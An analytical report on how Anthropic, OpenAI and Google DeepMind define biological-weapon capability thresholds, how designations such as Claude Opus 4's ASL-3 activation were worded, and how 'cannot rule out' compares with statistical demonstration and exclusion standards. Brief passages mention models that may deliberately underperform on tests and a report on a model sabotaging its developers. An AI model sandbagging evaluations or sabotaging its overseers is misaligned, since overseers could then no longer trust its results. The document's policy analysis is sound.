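# "Cannot rule out" as the test for declaring a biological capability threshold crossed, and what it does to forecasts

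## Biological capability thresholds and what a declaration of crossing does

Several large AI developers publish capability thresholds in advance. These describe abilities that would oblige the developer to guard a model more strongly. Biological thresholds concern how much a model could help someone obtain, make or use a biological weapon. They are often part of a wider category called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

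In 2025 two developers switched on the stronger safeguards tied to a biological capability threshold without first finding that their models had the ability in question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under the protections attached to its CBRN threshold. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. Anyone who had forecast that a model would cross a biological threshold that year could not easily tell whether they had been right, because the safeguards were on but nobody had established whether the models had the ability.

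### Safety frameworks and their if-then promises

The thresholds appear in documents called frontier safety frameworks or policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these documents as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published a policy that September, and METR has since counted twelve developers with one.

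Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite of its policy, describes the original principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the developer brings in stricter safeguards. The safeguards are conditional partly because strong ones take money and staff and get in the way of legitimate users, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) reserves the strictest for the models that pose the greatest risk. They are also conditional because nobody can yet specify what protections a much more capable model will need.

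The "if" could refer to something other than capability. *Issue Brief* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI firms, compares four candidates. A threshold on computing power is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly. A threshold on risk itself, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, measures the right thing, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. Developers can also describe a threat scenario and assess how much the model contributes to it, though realistic scenarios are hard to define. Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise, because they track risk more closely than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk itself.

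Under that compromise, a model could cross a biological threshold without an attack becoming likely. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles, such as access to a laboratory and materials.

### The definitions

OpenAI published its thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and rewrote them in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The table below gives two versions of Anthropic's thresholds, one from the policy that took effect on 14 May 2025 and one from the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and its row gives the wording that the Frontier Model Forum reproduced in May 2025.

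| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | How much help, and compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2023) | An expert, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field | Expert: a novel threat. Person with basic training: a CBRN threat | Expert: the model "enables" the work. Person with basic training: "meaningfully improved assistance". No baseline year |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | A novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" over the tools available in 2021 |
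| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | An expert, or nobody, where the model works through connected tools without human intervention | Expert: a highly dangerous novel threat. Model alone: the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat | The model "can enable" the expert, or completes the cycle itself |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | CBRN weapons, with no requirement of novelty | "Significantly" more than with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year |
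| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | CBRN development, for instance through novel weapons design | Enough for a team at the level of new biology PhDs to approximate a world-class state programme |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with a basic technical background | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" |
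| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The model stands in for a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN level (version 2.0), as the Frontier Model Forum gives it | A low-resourced actor | Dual-use scientific protocols that bear on a mass casualty event | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause such an event. No baseline year |

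The rows have much in common. The Frontier Model Forum found its member firms converging on one core threshold, which is whether a model helps people with limited scientific expertise more than other available resources do. It also found that every firm says this help must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but that the field hasn't agreed on how much help that means. Two developers could therefore look at the same test results, apply nearly the same wording and reach different answers.

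OpenAI's definition of High changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, a model could reach High by enabling a novice to create a threat or by enabling an expert to develop a novel one, even a weak one. In 2025, only enabling novices still counts as High. Enabling experts to develop novel threats counts as Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its tracked categories. A forecast from early 2024 that a model would reach "High" for CBRN is therefore about a different event than a forecast with the same wording from late 2025.

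Anthropic's 2025 policy defines the CBRN-3 threshold in two different ways. The summary table describes help to "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons, while the appendix with the detailed definitions describes help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Read literally, the appendix sets a lower bar, since significant help with a single stage would be enough. The 2026 text keeps the "and". Anthropic also acknowledged in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it keeps a list of particular capabilities of concern. It treats that list as sensitive, so outsiders have only the published wording.

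Anthropic's 2026 policy heads its two rows "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons production. The shorter labels CB-1 and CB-2 are used in connection with its system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with their models. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of one such card, equates CB-1 with the production of known weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, links CB-2 to novel weapons.

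The policy's version history lists a revision of CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas, the older text concerned assistance to moderately resourced, expert-backed teams, and Anthropic regards the new text as a clarification without a change of substance. That description is generous, because a model that made such a team much faster but still left it needing a world-leading specialist could meet the older wording and not the newer one.

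Google DeepMind's row is also out of date. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 2.0 came out in February 2025 and two more versions have followed, the latest being the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of 17 April 2026. In a post on the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had sharpened its definitions of the critical levels. The wording in the table therefore applies to determinations made in the months after February 2025 and should not be taken as the current wording.

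The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 High threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's CBRN-3 compares it with the online resources available in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum gives the argument for a fixed year. If the baseline rises with every new search engine and chatbot, each model looks like a small step even as absolute ability increases. The argument against is that a fixed baseline becomes less and less like the resources a real attacker would have, so a model can cross the threshold while adding little to what competing models already offer.

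### How developers test for the ability

Developers cannot run the decisive experiment, which would have untrained people try to build a weapon, so they rely on proxy tests, which measure skills that experts think the dangerous task requires. Knowledge benchmarks measure how well the model answers fixed questions or representative laboratory problems. In expert red-teaming, biosecurity specialists probe the model and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. In uplift trials, one group of people gets the model and another gets only ordinary resources such as internet search. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do on a task.

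OpenAI sorts its tests by cost. It runs automated evaluations on every covered model before release and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. It checks those results with "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies by outside parties. Anthropic and OpenAI both test versions of their models that seldom refuse requests, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in use, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from it.

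No single one of these scores is enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single evaluation is unlikely to show this unequivocally, and that it remains unclear which combination of evidence would. OpenAI describes making a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. In practice, a small number of people weigh indirect results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can overrule. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

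### What a designation sets off

A designation is the developer's published decision to treat a model as at or above a threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Separate language models monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also runs slower monitoring after the fact and offers rewards to outside researchers who report ways around the defences. Vetted organisations can obtain exemptions for legitimate work. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft, such as limits on how much data can leave the network and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. The filters also block some harmless requests, and Anthropic pays for the extra computation.

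Under the 2025 policy, the designation also committed Anthropic to notifying a relevant part of the US government, checking that the model did not need the next level of protection, and not training models of equal or greater ability until it had met the ASL-3 security standard.

OpenAI requires a model at its High level to have safeguards against misuse before external release, plus security controls. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Under the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after safeguards, and would release only those whose second score was "medium" or lower. A model could therefore be High on the first score and Medium on the second. OpenAI dropped the second score in 2025, saying that re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model was a flawed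 approach, and now assesses each safeguard separately.

In 2026, Anthropic loosened the link between declaring a threshold crossed and the protections that follow. In 2025, it had expected CBRN-4 to require a further level of protection, ASL-4, including security against state-level thieves. For novel weapons, Anthropic now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations with governments. Its current policy lists much stronger security as a recommendation for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that a careful developer who pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe. Declaring the upper threshold crossed therefore commits Anthropic to less than the 2025 text suggested.

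### Ability, evidence and declaration

"Crossing the threshold" can refer to any of three things. In the strict sense, a model has crossed if people of the kind specified in the definition could use it to do what the definition describes, whether or not anyone knows this. Evidence is what tests and experts have found about whether the model has crossed, and it can be strong, weak or mixed. Designation is something the company does on a particular date and records in a document.

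Each developer chooses its own rule for deciding whether the evidence warrants declaring a threshold crossed. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it will "act as though the model has surpassed" it. A footnote adds that, for a substantial period, Anthropic might be unable to clear models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold. OpenAI wrote no equally explicit rule for inconclusive tests. Under its 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed or ask for deeper research, and OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross. Google DeepMind applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, so its use of safeguards does not by itself show that it believes a model has reached that level.

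A declaration may not match the model's actual ability. A company may designate a model that lacks the ability, which costs money and inconveniences legitimate users. It may also clear a model that has the ability, because the testers failed to draw it out or tested the wrong skill. Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether it had the ability, and said at the time that it might return the model to the older protections if further study showed that they sufficed. Such a reversal would have changed the designation because of new evidence, without any change in the model's ability.

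## How the wording of the determinations changed, 2023 to 2026

Until May 2025, Anthropic released all its models under its baseline protections, called ASL-2. In April 2025, OpenAI still held that none of its models could pose a severe biological risk. Both companies then published determinations that did not settle whether their models could pose such a risk.

### Models found to be below the threshold

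In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic reported that it had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risk and found it "strictly below ASL-3". (At the time, Anthropic used "ASL-3" for a level of danger as well as a set of safeguards, so a model could itself be called ASL-3.) Claude 2 and similar models gave information relevant to catastrophic misuse, but most of it did not raise the risk much beyond what search engines already allowed. They sometimes gave information that people could not easily find elsewhere, but too unreliably to matter much.

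The early clearances rested on weaker testing than wording such as "strictly" suggests. In the document that used that word, Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound" the capabilities of a generative model. A year later, in a review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It also found that, in one unnamed domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin its policy called for. Anthropic judged that neither gap had created more than minimal risk.

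OpenAI used similarly firm language in its April 2025 framework. It wrote that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models without safeguards "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology.

Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it released before Claude Opus 4, "sufficiently far below" the CBRN-3 threshold. That wording implies a margin between the model and the threshold. Anthropic also warned that the model had improved on some proxy tests related to biological weapons, and that later models might soon approach or cross the threshold.

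Anthropic continued to clear models after the uncertain wording began. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, it left the question open for Opus 4 but ruled out the ability for Sonnet 4, whose improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern".

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

In its determination on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". That sentence is about whether the model needed certain safeguards, and Anthropic made no claim about whether people with basic training could use the model to obtain a weapon.

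Anthropic left open whether Claude Opus 4 required the ASL-3 protections, but it determined that the model "does not require" the ASL-4 protections.

Anthropic gave two accounts of why it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one, the decision was based on test results. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tests, and some outside specialists who probed it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. In the other, Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to put its next most advanced model under stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it wanted to start learning how to improve them. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the decision reflected new evidence about the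 model.

It is also unclear whether the designation was voluntary. In the release announcement, Anthropic presented it as a choice, since the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But in the same text it described the higher safeguards as required whenever it had not determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. It had made no such determination for Claude Opus 4, so by its own description of the rule, it had to apply the safeguards.

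### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent is a version of OpenAI's assistant that can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

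OpenAI reported that it lacked definitive evidence that its model had the ability, whereas Anthropic reported that it could not rule the ability out. Both statements leave open whether the model had the ability. But a lack of definitive evidence cannot explain why a company would add safeguards, because OpenAI could have written the same sentence about a much weaker model without adding any.

OpenAI gave its actual reason in the lines that followed. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp of High capability", and ChatGPT agent was an incremental improvement on them. OpenAI believed that recent increases, though each might look minor in isolation, could together carry a model across the threshold. A company that compares each model only with the one before it could miss this crossing, because no single step may be large.

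OpenAI also paraphrased its threshold, which matters for scoring forecasts. The system card described High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm" and omitted the framework's comparison with 2021. The designation also covers chemistry, although OpenAI relied mainly on biological tests and used them as indicators for both fields.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI stated plainly that ChatGPT agent was below the High threshold for cybersecurity, where it performed about as well on tests as an earlier model, o3. So OpenAI was not generally treating new models as High.

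### What each developer asserted

The table classifies the biological determinations by what the developer claimed about the model. "Neither" means the developer did not say whether the model had crossed the threshold.

| Date | Model and level | Operative words | Assertion | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | A model similar to Claude 2, ASL-3 (Anthropic) | "strictly below ASL-3" | Not crossed | Nobody can firmly establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities |
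| Before May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | "sufficiently far below" | Not crossed | Some improvement on proxy tests; later models may cross |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's models to date, severe biological risk (OpenAI) | "aren't yet capable enough" | Not crossed | Future systems will need safeguards |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, ASL-3 (Anthropic) | "did not approach" the thresholds of concern | Not crossed | Modest but noteworthy improvement |
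| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, CBRN-3 (Anthropic) | "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 | Neither | Evaluation continues; the protections may come off |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-4 (Anthropic) | "does not require" ASL-4 | Not crossed | None |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High (OpenAI) | no "definitive evidence" | Neither | Treated as High as a precaution |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, CB-1 (*CB Threat Models*, a third party's summary) | "CB-1 threshold likely crossed" | Probably crossed, if the summary is accurate | Catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" |

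Anthropic may have dropped its 2025 caveat when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. An outsider's notes on the system card describe the non-novel weapons threshold as "likely crossed". If that was Anthropic's judgment, the company had moved from leaving the question open to thinking the threshold had probably been crossed. The evidence is weak, because the phrase may not be Anthropic's own.

The notes also don't make clear what justified the stronger wording. *CB Threat Models* says the model can give specific, actionable information that saves even experts substantial time, and that it can combine knowledge from several fields. But CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training. Saving an expert time is at most indirect evidence that a novice could succeed, because the expert may supply judgement and laboratory skill that the novice lacks.

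### Whether the standard changed or only the results

The written policies only partly support reading these determinations as a change of rule, in which developers asked for proof of danger before 2025 and proof of safety afterwards.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic meant its tests to be conservative "warning signs" that a model would trigger before it became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold safety margin between the warning signs and the level of concern. A model that fell just short of the warning signs in one test could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the level of concern.

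In 2023, Anthropic presumed that a model was below ASL-3 unless it set off an alarm, and did not have to make any further case. If an alarm did go off and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume without the safeguards only if it found the test too cautious and confirmed that the model neither posed the risk nor came close to it. Anthropic therefore already placed the burden on showing safety, but only after an alarm.

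The October 2024 version removed that presumption for models that went through full testing. Anthropic now had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless surprisingly good ways of enhancing finished models became widely accessible. This required four things:

- an argument that Anthropic had identified the likeliest and most serious forms of misuse and had missed none that carried substantial risk
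- tests giving "strong evidence that the model does not have the requisite skills"
- a demonstration that researchers with resources like a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful help from a version without safety training
- an informal forecast of how far the results might improve before the next full round of tests

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The 2025 policy kept both this rule and the footnote about models that Anthropic might be unable to clear, so the exclusion standard had been in writing for seven months when Claude Opus 4 was released.

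In the policy's version history, Anthropic explained that it had given up tests fixed in advance because they might miss emerging risks or be triggered well before a model reached the level that matters. It also judged the science of evaluation too immature to predict how large a safety margin should be. Without the fixed tests and margin, Anthropic needed another way to justify lighter safeguards, and it chose an affirmative argument that the model was far enough below the level that matters.

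Under the 2024 rule, Anthropic could clear a new model using evidence about an earlier one. It required the full case only for models "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met that description if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold on automated tests in risky fields, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment. Otherwise a new model needed no further testing.

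OpenAI's written rules developed differently. Its 2023 framework sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk. OpenAI defined each level by what a model does for its user and had no category for a model whose level was unknown. It applied caution in testing instead, promising to examine the "worst known case", including versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse.

OpenAI's 2025 framework applied the safeguards to systems that "cross this capability threshold". It has one rule that resembles the exclusion standard, for models that may deliberately do badly on tests. For these models, OpenAI proposed either working around the problem or using "a conservative upper bound" on their results. The rule does not cover biological tests that are inconclusive for other reasons. OpenAI went further than the framework required when it designated ChatGPT agent three months later.

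So the claim of a shift in 2025 is accurate for OpenAI's practice but misleading for Anthropic's rules. Anthropic adopted the "cannot rule out" test in October 2024, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the safeguards required when the capability can't be ruled out. The test results were not the only reason it was released under them. By May 2025 Anthropic had built these ASL-3 safeguards and had planned to use them on its next most advanced model whatever the evaluations showed, so it could release the model without first settling whether it had crossed the threshold.

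An exclusion standard determines what happens when a developer is not sure enough that a model falls below a threshold, but the developer still decides how sure it has to be. Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 is an example. It concerned a separate threshold for models that could automate AI research and development. Anthropic determined that the model did not cross this threshold, although "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic had handled its doubt about Claude Opus 4 differently under the same policy.

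### The standard for CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the finding on Claude Opus 4.6. The current version no longer includes the rule that Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. Instead, Anthropic promises to discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months.

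The same words apply to CB-1, for known weapons, and to CB-2, for novel ones. They do not require the capability to be demonstrated, or make failure to rule it out enough to cross the threshold. A company may believe that a model has crossed because the evidence points that way, or it may treat strong doubt as sufficient. Anthropic does not specify how confident it must be, or what happens when it has no settled belief.

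The lack of a rule for inconclusive findings matters less at CB-1, because Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections for models with that ability. Those protections are already in place, so Anthropic can extend them to a model whose ability is uncertain without developing new ones. At CB-2, a positive finding would widen the protections, and the text lets the company decide whether an inconclusive finding would too.

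Anthropic has kept the burden of showing safety in its policy but moved it to a later step. At both thresholds, it recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that the people concerned will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This argument is about the danger that remains after safeguards, whereas the 2024 policy required an argument about the model's ability. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously at CB-1, though it does not guarantee this, and it states no such expectation for CB-2.

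Anthropic uses different standards of evidence for other thresholds in the same table. It will consider the automated research threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, which is close to requiring a demonstration. For misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that might act against their developers' intentions, it is enough that sabotage with catastrophic consequences is "plausible", a standard Anthropic did not use for the biological thresholds.

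### Whether anyone has withdrawn a designation

Anthropic noted in its original 2023 policy that a model might move from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if defences against biological attack improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. To avoid a race to the bottom, Anthropic would not count the spread of competitors' language models as making that information more available.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if it determined the model "not to cross the ASL-3 capabilities threshold". In the announcement, Anthropic worded the condition as concluding that the model "has not surpassed" the threshold. Read literally, both conditions are easier to meet than the requirement for releasing a model under ASL-2, which was to show that it was sufficiently far below the threshold. A model just under the threshold could therefore have the safeguards removed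 even though it would not have qualified for release under ASL-2. The texts do not resolve this difference, which Anthropic may not have intended.

Neither Anthropic's update log, which runs to 26 May 2026, nor the version history in its July 2026 policy records a withdrawal. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because neither list records the activation of the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic's plans also suggest there was no withdrawal. It now promises to keep "equally or more robust measures over time" for models that can help with known weapons, and it does not mention returning any model to the older baseline.

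### A contrast from cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical. Someone who treated the August statement as a declaration that the threshold had been crossed would have recorded a date 25 days earlier than someone who waited for the September one.

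Part of the reason may be that cyber tests can resemble the dangerous task more closely than biology tests can. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI built a realistic imitation of a small online retailer's network and asked the model to break in and retrieve sensitive data. No model got far without help. A model that succeeded would have carried out the whole attack, which would have been fairly direct evidence of the ability. Developers have only proxy tests in biology, so further testing may not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold.

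## Showing a capability, excluding it, and failing to exclude it

Better tests would not remove the problem entirely. A trial that measured the dangerous ability directly would still have a limited number of participants, so it would give a range of plausible values that might include the threshold. The demonstration standard and the exclusion standard require different things of a developer in that case and no other.

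### The two standards

Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial and expresses the uplift as a ratio. An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference, and an uplift of 3 means people with the model succeeded three times as often as people without it. The developer reports a 95% confidence interval from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. Over many repetitions of the trial, 95% of such intervals would contain the true uplift. The threshold lies at an uplift of T.

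- If L is above T, the whole interval lies above the threshold, and the trial has demonstrated crossing.
- If U is below T, the whole interval lies below the threshold, and the trial has excluded crossing.
- If T lies between L and U, the trial has left crossing open.

A developer using the demonstration standard designates a model only if L is above T, while one using the exclusion standard designates a model unless U is below T. The table applies both rules to three invented models, with T set at 2.

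| Model | Interval for uplift | Result | Demonstration standard | Exclusion standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 to 4.1 | Crossing demonstrated | Designate | Designate |
| B | 0.7 to 1.6 | Crossing excluded | Do not designate | Do not designate |
| C | 0.8 to 2.8 | Crossing left open | Do not designate | Designate |

If the developer had recruited a quarter as many people, each interval would be twice as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. With the same estimates, model A's interval would run from 1.4 to 5.0 and model B's from 0.25 to 2.05, so both would now contain the threshold. The developer would designate none of the three models under the demonstration standard and all of them under the exclusion standard, even though the models had not changed.

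A smaller trial would usually change the estimates too, so the percentages here describe results over many trials. If a model's true uplift is 2.8 and the estimate typically misses the truth by about 0.2 (its standard error), the trial will show that the model has crossed the threshold about 98% of the time. With a quarter of the participants, that falls to 52%, and with a sixteenth, to 17%. For a model whose true uplift is 1.2, the same three trials rule out crossing 98%, 52% and 17% of the time. Under the exclusion standard, the developer would therefore designate this model in 2%, 48% and 83% of cases, even though it is below the threshold.

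A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to test badly under the demonstration standard and well under the exclusion standard. The exclusion standard also lets a developer skip the test if it accepts the safeguards.

Open results are common when samples are small. *An attempt to replicate action-effect learning and its generalization without stimulus-stimulus learning*, a psychology paper, reports simulations of 10,000 experiments for each of several designs, some with a real effect of moderate size (0.40 standard deviations). A result counted as clear only if the data were at least six times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. With 30 participants, 62% of the experiments were ambiguous, and with 57 participants, 33% were. When the required ratio was lowered to three, the ambiguous share at 30 participants fell to 44%, but the share that wrongly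 pointed to no effect rose from under 1% to 5%. Requiring weaker evidence therefore leaves fewer results open but wrongly rules out more real effects.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviews existing uplift studies of AI models, including work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and criticises them for inadequate sample sizes and missing control groups.

### A threshold without a number

The scheme above needs a value for T, but the published definitions require only "significant" or "meaningful" help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents, gives a framework that relies on "material uplift" a score of 25% for quantitative thresholds. Uplift studies could measure the uplift, but the framework doesn't specify how much is material. OpenAI's indicative thresholds don't supply a value for T either, since each is a pass mark for one proxy test.

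Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common numerical thresholds from expected harm. For each way of attacking, they multiplied the number of attempts per year (N), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P), and the harm a successful attempt does (h). The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it.

Their formula shows what someone would need to know to fix T. Suppose a model changes only the probability of success, from P₀ to u × P₀, where u is the uplift. The added harm is then N × P₀ × h × (u − 1). If society will tolerate at most X in added harm per year, the threshold lies at

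T = 1 + X / (N × P₀ × h).

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could base the calculation on estimates of existing losses, though they describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological attacks, they found too little evidence to support any number, because the attacks are rare and there is little data from which to estimate N, P₀ or h.

So a developer may not know precisely how large the uplift is, or what uplift would count as crossing the threshold. Adding participants reduces only the first uncertainty. Given Model A's interval of 2.3 to 4.1, someone who puts T at 2 would conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, while someone who puts T at 3 could not tell. A larger trial might not bring them to agree.

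### Why finding no significant uplift does not clear a model

Researchers often treat an inconclusive result as if it ruled out an effect. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that most clinical trials begin from a null hypothesis that two treatments work equally well. The researchers then calculate the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis were true. If the probability is below a chosen level, usually 5%, they call the difference significant and reject the null hypothesis. If it is higher, they have failed to reject the hypothesis, which does not show that the treatments work equally well.

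The statisticians Altman and Bland warned in the title of a 1995 paper that "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *Statistical significance and its critics* explains that a test may have had little chance of producing a significant result even if a real effect existed. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, adds that the conventional calculation can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. The mistake is common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* covers 278 claims about non-significant results in paper abstracts. Researchers claimed evidence of no effect in 63% of these cases, and correctly said that they found no significant difference in only 26%.

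Model C shows how this could go wrong in a biological evaluation. Its interval, 0.8 to 2.8, includes 1, so a developer could truthfully report that the model gave no significant uplift, even though the interval also includes uplifts well above the threshold of 2. The conventional test is also unsuited to this purpose because it compares the uplift with 1 instead of with the threshold. An interval of 1.2 to 1.7 would show a significant uplift and still exclude crossing the threshold.

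Statisticians have tests for whether an effect is large enough to matter, and *Null regions* compares two of them. In a minimum-effect test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is too small to matter, and the researcher tries to reject it. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher must reject it to claim that two things are practically the same. The usual procedure for equivalence, which *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* credits to Schuirmann and others, uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect above an upper bound and the other to rule out an effect below a lower bound.

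A biological evaluation needs only the upper bound, because nobody requires safeguards for a model that makes attackers less effective. The exclusion standard is therefore closest to a non-inferiority test, which has a single bound. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* states the rule for comparing a new diagnostic method with the standard one. The researchers choose a margin M and start from the hypothesis that the new method is worse by at least M. They reject this hypothesis only if the upper confidence limit for the shortfall is below M, and otherwise treat the new method as inferior.

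Both standards for designation can be written in the same way, with u for the true uplift:

| Standard | Starting assumption | The developer abandons it if |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | u ≤ T (not crossed) | L is above T |
| Exclusion | u ≥ T (crossed) | U is below T |

A developer applying either rule must choose a confidence level. With a 95% interval, it has a 2.5% chance of clearing a model that lies exactly on the threshold. A lower confidence level narrows the interval but raises that chance. For model C, the upper limit would fall below 2 only at a confidence level of about 30% or lower, and at 30% the developer would clear a model exactly on the threshold about a third of the time.

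### Three meanings of "cannot rule out"

No developer has stated its biological determinations as an interval of this kind. Developers report the outcome in words, and "cannot rule out" could mean at least three things.

"Cannot rule out" could mean that the ability is logically possible, so that supposing the model has it involves no contradiction. This is true of every language model ever released. A slightly stronger reading is that the developer has not excluded the ability with certainty. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (2001) calls this the Cartesian sense of possibility, and in that sense it is possible that the reader has no body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example of a detective who has the butler's fingerprints on the gun, powder burns on the butler's hands, and film of him committing the murder. This evidence doesn't logically entail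 that the butler did it, so if ruling something out requires such entailment, the detective can't rule out his innocence. A developer that used the phrase this way would have to declare that every model it made had crossed the threshold.

The phrase could also mean that the test results are compatible with the model having the ability. This is true of model C but not model B, so on this reading the statement gives some information about the evidence. How much it gives depends on the tests, since a developer that had run none could make the same statement about any model.

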